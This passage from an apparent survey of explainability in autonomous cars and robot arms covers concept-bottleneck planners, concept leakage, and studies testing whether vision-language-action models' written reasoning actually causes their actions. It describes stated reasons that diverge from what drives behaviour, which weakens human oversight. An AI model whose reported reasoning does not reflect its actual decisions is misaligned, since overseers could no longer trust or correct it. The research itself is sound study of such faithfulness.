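Removing the cone showed that the car didn't need it to stop. The cone could still have been a cause, because the cone and the imaginary vehicle might each have been enough to stop the car. For the same reason, opening the corridor door didn't rule out the door. Removing the cone also doesn't prove that the "approaching stopped vehicle" score made the car brake. To test that directly with a do-operation on the planner, an engineer could replay the recorded scene, force the score to zero for every candidate trajectory, and see whether the planner then selects one that keeps the car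 moving.

Even if it did, the concept would give only the immediate cause of the stop. The driver would still not know why the planner registered a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. The engineers gave "past training data" as the reason, but the screen did not show it. Similarly, the cube-stacking robots could report that a cube was off centre but not why the gripper had put it there.

### The cyclist

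The other misleading object was a cyclist. The car stopped every time it approached one on the test track, so the safety driver thought it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist. But the on-screen score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate safety system had braked when the car got too close. MIT AeroAstro attributes the planner's choices to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports more specifically that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists.

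The driver's first belief was partly right. The car had detected the cyclist and stopped because of the cyclist, but the driver was wrong about which part of the car was responsible. This makes the test hard to score by the driver's predictions. On this track, someone who believes "it sees the cyclist and will stop" predicts correctly every time, and so does someone with the better belief, "the planner would hit the cyclist, and a backup stops the car at the last moment". Their predictions differ only where the backup brakes too late or doesn't brake at all, which is where the driver's extra caution would matter.

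If the planner received no information about cyclists, the classifier had none either, and its score could depend only on things that tend to accompany cyclists in the training data, such as the car's own speed or the other traffic. A low score therefore didn't mean that the planner had checked for cyclists and found none, though it looked the same on the screen. The driver still drew a sensible conclusion from it in this case.

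The low score on the screen was a reason for suspicion, but it took an investigation to find the cause. A classifier can also give a low score when the planner has taken the cyclist fully into account, because the classifier is bad at recognising cyclists. To tell these cases apart, the driver would need to know how often the score rises when a cyclist is close and in the planner's input.

### People who watched online

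The 2024 version of the work included an online study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who had CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

This large difference shows that people took in what was on the screen. But a false explanation could have had the same effect. If a text generator had written "I am stopping for a parked van", readers would probably also have agreed less that the car was stopping for a cone. The ratings measure whether an explanation changes what people believe, so they aren't evidence that the explanation is faithful. They also don't measure whether people would have predicted the car's next stop or noticed a danger in time, and no participant had to brake or take the wheel.

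The published version came closer to testing whether people could predict what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, which is a better comparison than no information. The researchers reported that the concepts helped people predict the car's actions, including during surprising events in the larger study.

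In that larger study, a person drove the car during the recordings on public roads, so the concepts on the screen can't have caused the movements that viewers saw. They may still have revealed something about the planner. The result is good evidence that a few well-chosen concept names help people follow a traffic scene. It is weaker evidence about people riding in a self-driving car, and the study didn't test whether they would take over in time. The Rundown, citing the researchers' project page, also reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen and that a production version would have to avoid distracting them.

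### A high score is not always the reason

The screen shows how active each concept is, which differs from how much the concept contributed to the choice. In an invented case with two trajectories and two concepts, the reward layer simply multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results.

| | Weight | Score if the car keeps its speed | Score if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to another vehicle | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
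| Approaching stopped vehicle | −2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total reward | | −1.9 | −1.3 |

The car brakes because the total for braking, −1.3, is higher than the total for keeping its speed, −1.9. A driver who glances at the screen sees "close to another vehicle" at 0.9 and will probably take that as the reason. But this score is the same for both trajectories, so it doesn't affect the choice. Forcing it to zero raises both totals by 0.9, and the car still brakes. The car brakes instead of keeping its speed because the trajectories' scores on the other concept differ by 0.3. If an engineer forced that score to 0.2 for both trajectories, their totals would tie.

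All the numbers in the example are causes of the rewards, so the explanation is causally faithful in Tomov's sense. It can still fail to answer a contrastive question such as "why brake and not keep going?" To answer that, the screen would have to compare the chosen trajectory with the foil, in which the car keeps going, and show the concepts that made the difference. The reward layer has everything needed for that comparison, so this is a limit of the display more than of the method.

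### Wrong about the road three times in four

In the 2024 version, the concept classifier had a precision of 23 percent, meaning that more than three in four of its concept detections were wrong. The Rundown notes that the validation results in the published version also contain classification errors.

Part of the explanation is probably that many of the concepts are rare. In the data that Phan-Minh and colleagues used for DriveIRL, for example, only 6.2 percent of driving scenarios carried the tag "Close". If a classifier caught 80 percent of these cases and raised a false alarm in 18 percent of the others, then out of 1,000 scenarios it would correctly report about 50 and wrongly report about 170, a precision of 23 percent. It would still be right about 82 percent of the time overall, and the concept would be nearly four times as likely to be present after a report as before it. A planner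 can use that signal, but a driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" and looks for one will usually not find it.

Low precision alone doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, just as false alarms didn't make the cube-stacking robot's explanations unfaithful. The researchers count the imaginary vehicle near the cone as an error because no such vehicle was on the road, but it was the most useful thing the screen could have shown.

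If the reward layer treated every report of a stopped vehicle as a reason to brake, a precision of 23 percent would mean that most of this braking was unnecessary, and the car could hardly drive as well as top algorithms. If CW-Net does drive that well with a classifier of similar quality, its reward layer must be using more information than whether the classifier reports a stopped vehicle. It may have learned to ignore middling scores, or to interpret one concept's score in light of the others. It may also be using information in the scores that has little to do with the concepts' names.

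### What else a concept score can carry

Researchers call this last possibility leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it, and Y the thing the network has to decide. The concept leaks information about the decision if

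I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Leakage means that a concept score carries more information about the decision, Y, than the concept itself could. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottlenecks, measures leakage by taking the difference between these two amounts of information, dividing it by the total uncertainty about Y, and averaging over the concepts.

The most detailed evidence comes from networks that identify which of 200 bird species is in a photograph, using concepts such as the colour of a wing. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concept labels that people had assigned to each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 percent of the time. Well-known concept bottleneck models achieve more than 70 percent, so the labelled concepts alone don't seem to explain their accuracy.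 However, the labels are noisy because only one person labelled each photograph, and some of the extra accuracy may come from real detail that a yes-or-no label misses. The researchers therefore treat their result as a rough reference rather than an upper limit.

When the researchers limited each concept score to a small patch of the photograph, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Much of the information in the scores had therefore come from other parts of the picture. When the researchers also trained the scores to help identify the species, the classifier's accuracy rose to 55 percent, but the scores described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

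Small patches didn't entirely solve the problem. In one setting, the training labels were the same for every photograph of a species, and the network often recognised body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good clue to the species and therefore to all the labels. The "close to cyclist" score could have worked similarly, because a classifier without any information about cyclists can only learn from clues that tend to appear with them.

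These percentages for birds may not apply to cars, but CW-Net's design gives a reason to expect leakage. The reward layer has to rank around a hundred trajectories, many of which differ only slightly in speed. If each concept were just present or absent, most of these trajectories would have the same concepts and therefore the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. If the concept scores are the reward layer's only input, they have to carry the small differences, for instance as scores of 0.31 and 0.34 for "approaching stopped vehicle", both of which a driver would read as "probably not".

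Because of leakage, correcting a concept can have unintended effects. As Saralajew and colleagues explain, a person who looks at the beak and corrects the beak score gives the network a number that meant something else during training. Suppose an engineer tries to stop the phantom braking by forcing "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero on an empty road. If the score also carries information about how fast each trajectory is, the forced value erases that too, and the car may change its speed in ways unrelated to stopped vehicles. The stated reason would still be a cause of the action, but changing it wouldn't change the action in the way the explanation implies.

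Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always bad, contrary to the usual view. Developers can rarely list every concept that a decision needs. When the list is incomplete, a network that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, so it needs some leakage to perform well. On this view, the leakage is benign if the network still responds properly when people set the concepts to their correct values, and developers can encourage this by training the network with corrected concepts. The list is surely incomplete for driving, because no screen that a driver could read would have room for all the gaps and speeds that matter. I think this answers the objection that CW-Net should have no leakage, but whether its leakage is benign depends on what the car does when somebody forces a score.

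A simple way to test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer carry any information about the picture or the answer, and then retrain the model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this test. If the retrained model still gives good answers, it must be getting them from something other than the concepts. The paper's other test found strong leakage in one type of model, whose final layer reads continuous concept scores. Engineers could shuffle CW-Net's labels in the same way and measure how well the retrained system still mimics the original planner. If it did so almost perfectly, the name "close to cyclist" would have little to do with why that concept's score is useful.

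They could also round every score to yes or no before the reward layer uses it, as in some models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. This would remove the small differences between scores, but for the reason above it would probably leave the planner with many ties. The ties might be acceptable if the planner broke them with a separate rule that the driver is told about, such as choosing the smoothest ride. The driver would then know that the planner uses the concepts to choose between broad options and comfort to choose among those that tie.

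### Explaining the planner and explaining the car

Even a planner with perfectly clean concepts is only one part of the car. In the cyclist test, the car stopped although the planner had chosen to drive on, so no explanation of the planner's choice could have accounted for the stop.

This can happen often when engineers test an experimental planner on the road, because they surround it with other systems meant to correct it. CW-Net ran on the car through one of these systems. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes the program, which treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch. It works out limits from the map and the predicted movements of other road users, then computes a new trajectory that follows the sketch as closely as possible within those limits.

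Tests with another learned planner, Urban Driver, show how much such a program can hide about a planner. In simulation, the planner averaged 0.057 front collisions per scenario when Lab2Car followed its sketches and ignored obstacles, and 0.008 when Lab2Car also applied limits for obstacles. On a private track, without limits for moving vehicles, the safety driver had to take over twice to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. With the limits on, the driver never had to take over for that reason. A passenger would have concluded that the planner had learned to stop behind other cars, when Lab2Car's limits had made the difference.

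Urban Driver also tended to get stuck after stopping because it repeatedly planned to stay where it was, a problem unrelated to Lab2Car. So a car could stand still for either of two reasons, which needed different repairs. The table shows what a concept screen like CW-Net's could reveal about different kinds of stop, assuming the car has all of these systems.

| What makes the car stop | What the concept screen can show |
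|---|---|
| The planner scores a braking trajectory highest | The concept scores behind that choice |
| A safety filter has removed the faster trajectories | Nothing about why they are missing |
| Lab2Car sets a limit because of an obstacle | Nothing about the limit |
| Emergency braking overrides the plan | Nothing about the override |

The screen looks the same in all four cases. A driver can notice that none of the active concepts fits the stop, as the safety driver did with the cyclist, but only if the driver can already see what the car should be reacting to. This wouldn't have worked at night with an unlit cyclist. The screen could also mislead the driver. If "approaching stopped vehicle" happens to be high while emergency braking stops the car for a pedestrian, the driver sees a plausible reason that didn't cause the stop.

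Showing the planned trajectory next to the car's actual movement would close some of this gap, and CW-Net already produces a trajectory with its explanations. If the planned path continues through the cyclist while the car brakes hard, the driver can immediately see that something other than the planner is braking, without interpreting a probability.

The driver would need an explanation from the other system to learn what that something is. A car could choose between several explainers, as Love, Gebellí and colleagues' home robot does, but looking for the part that failed wouldn't be enough. In the cyclist test, the backup worked as intended, and the planner lacked the information to detect its own mistake. The car would have to choose the explainer for whichever system controlled the brakes.

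## Models that state reasons in words before they act

CW-Net can explain a path only with concepts that its designers listed in advance. Newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short text of their own, the reasoning trace, before they choose a path. For example, a model might write that the car is slowing for a cyclist. A passenger can read the trace without training, and the model finishes it before the car moves, but the stated reason isn't necessarily what caused the model to choose that path.

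### From camera images to a sentence to a path

Much of the evidence comes from NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which other researchers can download and alter. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's description of the first version that reasons in words, sets out three steps:

1. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, a navigation instruction.
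2. It writes the trace piece by piece. Each piece depends on all of these inputs and on the text so far.
3. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise into a path, which consists of an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second.

The model learned to write traces from examples that NVIDIA calls "chain of causation" data. Explanations in older driving datasets were often vague or cited irrelevant things like sunny weather. Some cited events from later in the video, which the driver couldn't have known about. NVIDIA's labellers, both people and programs, first find the moment of decision in a recording. They can cite only causes from the video before that moment. From a fixed list, they choose at most one speed decision, such as yielding, and at most one steering decision, such as nudging sideways within the lane. They then write a sentence linking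 the causes to the decisions.

These rules exclude impossible causes, but the labeller still has to guess why the driver acted as they did. For example, a driver who slowed near a pedestrian may have slowed for the junction. Alpamayo therefore learns to write the reason that a labeller would give, much as the *Frogger* system learned to produce what a player would say. Unlike the *Frogger* system, Alpamayo passes the text to its action expert before the action expert computes the path.

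NVIDIA reports that the reasoning model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicted paths, and had 25 percent fewer close encounters in simulation. The reasoning seems to help the car drive better, but it could do that without causing any particular movement.

### A second route from the image to the path

The action expert doesn't have to use the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each of its layers reads the vision-language model's stored internal values for the whole sequence, which covers the images, the recent movements, the prompt and the trace. That leaves two routes to the path:

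- images → trace → path
- images → path

The network could compute the braking directly from the images and write a sentence about the pedestrian from the same images. The sentence and the braking would then agree because they share a cause, as the low battery and the long trips do in the delivery robot's logs. CW-Net removes the direct path from images to decision by making the decision pass through its concepts.

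Training does little to make the action expert rely on the text rather than the images. The expert learns to reproduce the paths of human drivers, and the images contain details that a sentence leaves out, such as the exact position of the kerb. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) observes that reasoning traces in such systems often serve as "one-shot commentary" on the scene and the action. Its own model drafts a rough plan, describes what the plan would lead to, and revises the plan before computing a path. The text is meant to guide the revision, although the revised plan could still come from the images.

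Training a general-purpose model to drive may also make the content of its text worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from and finds that the driving models score 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect in traffic. It leaves open whether their stated reasons reflect causal reasoning or only fluent description.

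### What it takes for the text to produce the action

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the decision. They first checked whether the two improve together by comparing Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each text fitted the scene. They also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

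Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error most reliably in scenes where it also improved the text. But the error also fell in scenes where neither text fitted, and in some where the older text was better, so better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations. The 200 scenes fall into several small groups, and this comparison can't show what caused the path.

Their formal account uses a planner that writes three pieces of text: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision about speed and steering (z₃). Let o be what the planner observes and a the path. In a fully faithful planner, each piece depends only on the piece before it:

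P(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) · P(z₂ | z₁) · P(z₃ | z₂) · P(a | z₃)

In a real planner of this type, the last factor is P(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o), which leaves the second route open.

The trace mediates the action if the images affect the path only through the text. Foutter and colleagues define this with a do-operation. If an engineer replaces the justification with another one, z₂′, the path should follow

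P(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = Σ P(z₃ | z₂′) · P(a | z₃)

where the sum runs over the possible decisions z₃. The observation o appears on the left but not on the right, so once the engineer has set the justification, the images make no further difference. In the researchers' example, changing the decision from lane keeping to turning right has to produce a right turn, and nothing in the images may pull the car back into its lane.

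No usable car could fully meet this definition. The words "turn right" don't give the radius of the corner, so a planner can't steer by them alone. An explanation can be faithful without meeting the definition, because the images can supply whatever the stated reason leaves open. The definition is more useful as the far end of a scale than as a pass-or-fail test.

### Consistent text can still be idle

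Training a planner directly on the formula would require a huge number of edited traces. Foutter and colleagues therefore replace the formula with consistency among the observation, the three pieces of text and the path, which a judge can check by reading.

Consistency is provably necessary for mediation. If the trace mediates the action, each piece passes its information to the next, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. A contradiction therefore shows that the trace does not mediate the action.

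Consistency between a planner's stated reason and its action does not show that the reason caused the action. A planner could compute its braking and its sentence separately from the same images and still pass every consistency check, but deleting the sentence would not change the path.

The proof of necessity also assumes that each step follows from the ordinary meaning of the step before. It needs this assumption because the formula only restricts where the path gets its information. A planner that turned left every time it wrote "turn right" would satisfy the formula, since its text would completely control its path, but it would fail any sensible check.

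### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, that estimates the probability that a trace passes each of five checks:

- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path carries out the justification.

The last check catches paths that fit a broad decision, such as lane keeping, but contradict the more specific reason given for it.

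The researchers collected 40,000 traces, including many with deliberate errors, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge them. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's verdicts matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained the critic, a small open model, to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87 percent.

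The researchers used Pinocchio as part of the reward when they trained a driving planner. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was

−(trajectory error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

where each c is Pinocchio's probability for one check. The logarithm makes clear contradictions expensive. A probability of 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3.

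The planner was trained on American roads. The table shows how it and three alternatives performed on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Main reward in the last stage of training | All checks passed | Description matches image | Path matches justification | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stage skipped) | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Trajectory error only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
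| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by a model | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Trajectory error and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio more than doubled the share of fully consistent traces, but its trajectory error was about 4 percent higher than with the error-only reward. Its lead over the best rival is much smaller, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 points on American roads. The comparison is also biased towards Pinocchio, because it was trained on Gemini's ratings and Gemini then scored the results. A planner that had learned patterns specific to Gemini's ratings would score well too. The rival was better at describing what was in the image.

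The second row of the table shows why consistency isn't enough. That planner got no reward for the content of its text, yet its share of fully consistent traces rose from 27.7 to 43.4 percent. Most of the rise probably came from better driving, since a more sensible path is more likely to fit a sensible sentence, whether or not the sentence influences it.

### Sixty-six inserted hazards

A planner that acts on its written reasoning should change both that reasoning and its path when something unexpected appears on the road. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 German road scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether the reasoning and the path each responded suitably to the hazard, and whether the two responses were consistent with each other.

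| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both, and they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers call the result in the last column a 1.6-fold improvement. If each planner ran each scene once, that means about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in the middle column, about 21 scenes against 10, is better evidence that the new planner reacts to hazards more often.

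The car's path was a suitable response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but the text matched the path in only five. In about 16 scenes, therefore, the car reacted to a hazard and the text did not explain the reaction. The most likely explanation is that the planner was using the direct route from the images. A passenger reading the text in these scenes would not have learned why the car was braking.

### Changing the text and watching the car

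A more direct test is to change the text, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting paths. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed the stated decision, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted the text. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to correct for sensitivity to wording alone.

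In Alpamayo 1.5, which has had more reinforcement learning than R1, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is about 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and action is weak. The comparison may understate the link, because blanking the cameras removes the model's view of the road, whereas changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move a car by only a metre or so. The measure also records how far the path moved, but not whether it moved the way the new text described.

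Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text changed its driving hardly more than paraphrasing the text did. So the model can drive without the text, but text that contradicts the scene still makes it deviate from its path.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in the same model, using the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20 metres less in six seconds with an inserted text about a car ahead than with its own text. On another route, its own text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four attempts. With a text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. This is strong evidence that the imaginary obstacles in its text had caused it to get stuck.

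Alpamayo was not trained on CARLA's artificial images, however, and it may rely more on its text when the images are unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. The effects were three to five times weaker in the older R1 model. Reinforcement learning aimed at making text and action agree may have strengthened the link between them in version 1.5, but that version also has a stronger language model and more training data, which could also explain the difference.

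The two groups also found models whose text and action agree for the wrong reasons. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the speed of a model called ORION matched its text 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the situation. Inserting one of its braking texts at other moments of a drive shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text clearly affects its path, but the meaning of the text seems to matter little.

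In 187 of 202 scenes, AutoVLA, another of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, went to the side it had stated. But reversing its stated decision had less than half the effect of deleting the text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn.

In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the text does influence the path, but the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers' scoring method may explain part of this, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, a passenger can't rely on a stated "left" to predict where the car will be six seconds later.

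If the reasoning text has some influence on the car, more accurate text should lead to better driving. To test this, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a separate model to estimate whether a reasoning trace would turn out correct while Alpamayo 1.5 was still writing it. When a correct trace looked unlikely, the system favoured words that made one more likely. Another AI model judged 75.9 percent of the traces correct without this steering and 90 percent with it.

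In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32. But the researchers chose those drives because the unsteered car had strayed far from the human driver's path, and drives chosen for bad results tend to go better when repeated. Their percentages imply that collisions rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588 drives. The steered car still stayed about 5 percent closer to the human path across all the drives, so better text probably helps a little.

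### A robot arm that does nearly as well without its text

Similar tests on robot arms suggest when a trace matters. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a short plan and then produces ten movements at once. The last stage of training rewarded the model for completing the task, and slightly for correct formatting, but never for the content of its plan. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the model succeeded 96.8 percent of the time with its own text, 96.5 percent with placeholders in place of the text, and 85.1 percent with random text.

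Yin and colleagues explain this with two channels. The model uses the text when it is coherent, and otherwise falls back on what it has learned to do from images. Random text does harm because the model still tries to use it. Most of the damage was in one group of tasks, where success fell from 96.8 to 60.2 percent. These tasks all start from the same scene, so the images alone can't show which one the robot should do.

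The researchers also trained the model without any reasoning, using the same kind of reinforcement learning. It reached 93.8 percent, compared with 97.0 percent for the version trained with reasoning. When they masked the reasoning text of that second version, it still reached 96.5 percent, so most of the benefit remained. Learning to write plans seems to have made the model better at the tasks, whether or not it later used the plans. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, much of this reasoning is functional without being faithful.

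Text should matter more when habits learned from images stop working. To test this, Yin and colleagues limited the robot arm's joints so that the arm had to reach the same objects with different movements.

| Model | Normal | Joints limited | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model without reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| Before reinforcement learning, own text | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
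| Before reinforcement learning, text masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, own text | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, text masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the arm much better at coping with limited joints, but apparently not by making it depend more on its text. With the joints limited, masking the text lowered success by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and by 3.8 points after it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the text was decoration before reinforcement learning, since that version lost as much success as a model without reasoning, and that reinforcement learning turned the text into a real planning signal. The masking results don't support the second conclusion.

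Karnik and colleagues found even less dependence on the text when they ran DeepThinkVLA on a harder version of the tasks, with 100 attempts in each condition. It succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 with corrected text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. With so few attempts, these differences could all be due to chance, but they are not evidence that correct text helps.

They also checked how the gripper moved after the robot had stated in text that it would grasp or release something. It moved as stated in 9.0 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 percent and hardly moved in the rest. The cases without movement are weak evidence of a mismatch, because a robot can reasonably state that it is going to grasp a cup while it is still reaching for it. The opposite movements are stronger evidence. After stating that it would release an object, the robot closed its gripper nearly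 three times as often as it opened it.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result from the same model by also changing the instruction. On the ten tasks that share one scene, the robot succeeded 97.3 percent of the time with the right instruction. When they swapped the object in the instruction for another and the model wrote its trace from this wrong instruction, success fell to 11.5 percent. Keeping the wrong instruction but inserting the trace the model would have written for the right one raised success to 59.3 percent, with an improvement on all ten tasks.

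In this last condition, the trace was the robot's only source of information about the right goal, and the robot often acted on it. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was always correct, so the robot could do the task without using its trace. The two results are consistent if the trace influences the action mainly when it contains information that the images and instruction don't. It rarely does in ordinary use, because the model writes it from those same images and instruction. Trinh and colleagues show that the trace can affect the action, which matters for people who want to correct a robot by editing its trace. Their result doesn't settle whether an unedited trace reports why the robot moved.

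### Reasoning without words

As Trinh and colleagues note, some robot models now reason in predicted images or internal states instead of text, and text is the only one of the three that a person can read and rewrite.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling movement, because a step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many separate bursts of movement and gives little guidance about the next one. Words also express exact positions and forces poorly. Their model represents its intermediate reasoning as vectors (lists of numbers) and never turns them into text. It produces a small set of these vectors before movement begins and uses them for the whole planned sequence.

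To keep the vectors from becoming a meaningless by-product, the researchers train a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, to predict the correct movements using the first network's vectors. They also leave out one shortcut that could have let the model produce movements without using the vectors. But the part of the model that produces movements still receives the camera images, so here too it can still go directly from image to action.

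Engineers might choose this design because it succeeded more often than an existing model, π0.5. On simulated tasks with changed conditions, its average success rate was 64 percent, compared with 58 percent for π0.5. Most of the gain came when objects had moved or the goal had changed. On two real robots, its average success rate on parts of tasks was higher than π0.5's, by 40.4 percent on one robot and 26.3 percent on the other.

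Wu and colleagues want reasoning that other models can share and verify, as people do with language. Their check shows that a near-copy of the model can use the vectors, which doesn't help a person standing next to the robot, because a wrong vector would give her no warning. But if DeepThinkVLA states that it is holding a pot when its gripper is empty, she can see the mistake and stop the robot.

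An engineer can still test whether the reasoning affects the action by changing a vector and watching the movement, but has no way to describe the change in words before making it. Another program could learn to translate the vectors into sentences, but its translations might only be plausible guesses. To check them, someone would have to alter a vector so that the translation changed from "grasp the cup" to "grasp the bowl", and see which one the robot picked up.

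## Redirecting a robot by correcting its stated plan

If a robot writes a plan before it moves, a person who disagrees with the plan can correct it. Suppose she asked for a screwdriver and reads that the robot is about to pick up the hammer. She could stop the robot, or she could change "hammer" to "screwdriver" and let it continue. She doesn't need a joystick or any knowledge of how the robot computes its movements. But the correction helps only if the movements follow the text, and several of the models that Manalu, Karnik and others tested followed their written plans only loosely.

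### Three levels of correction

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot arm to write a text before it acts. In the text, the robot restates the task, lists the steps of a plan, picks the current step and gives a direction such as "move left". It also gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the text showed that the robot had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver.

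For the correction experiment, the researchers chose tasks on which the arm succeeded only 32 percent of the time. An operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's text to fit the remark, and the system held the new text fixed for five steps. With these corrections, the arm succeeded 80 percent of the time.

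OpenVLA and RT-2-X, two models that don't write out their reasoning, also got one remark per attempt, which ChatGPT worked into their instructions, but they improved less. This suggests that the written plan is a good place for a correction, but the models also differed, so the smaller improvement may not be due to where the correction was made.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lets an operator correct the robot's description of its next movement. The model first predicts a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then computes the movement from the phrase, the task and the camera image. If the phrase on the screen is wrong, the operator can press a key and type another. The model then uses the typed phrase instead of its own until the operator changes it or hands back control.

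The phrases reliably match the robot's movements because a program derived them from recordings of its motion. In the training data, "move arm left" always goes with a movement that is mainly to the left. The labellers of the driving data, however, had to guess a driver's reasons. The robot can still adapt how it carries out a phrase to the scene. Given "move arm forward", it tilted its arm slightly when reaching for a napkin and turned its gripper when a cereal dispenser was in the way.

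On eight kitchen tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded 40 percent of the time on its own and nearly always with live corrections. The researchers then trained it on 30 corrected episodes per task, which raised its success without help to 63 percent. When they trained RT-2, an older model without the phrases, on the same number of episodes corrected by remote control, its success fell from 25 to 13 percent. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-controlled movements were too unlike those RT-2 had learned. RT-H produced its own movements even during a correction.

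Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used speech to correct a two-armed robot on longer jobs: packing three things into a small bag, making trail mix and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. One network chooses a verbal instruction every four seconds, and a second carries it out. A person can say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which the second network receives in place of the first network's instruction.

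The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. The system saved each correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the person spoke to allow for reaction time. The researchers later trained the first network on these records. After that, the robot sometimes instructed itself to open its gripper wider before retrying a grasp.

| System | What the correction replaces | Success alone | With live corrections | Alone, after training on corrections |
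|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawalski and colleagues | The written plan | 32% | 80% | – |
| Belkhale and colleagues | The phrase for the current movement | 40% | near 100% | 63% |
| Shi and colleagues | The instruction for the current skill | 0–85%, depending on the stage | 15 to 50 points higher | 15 to 45 points higher |

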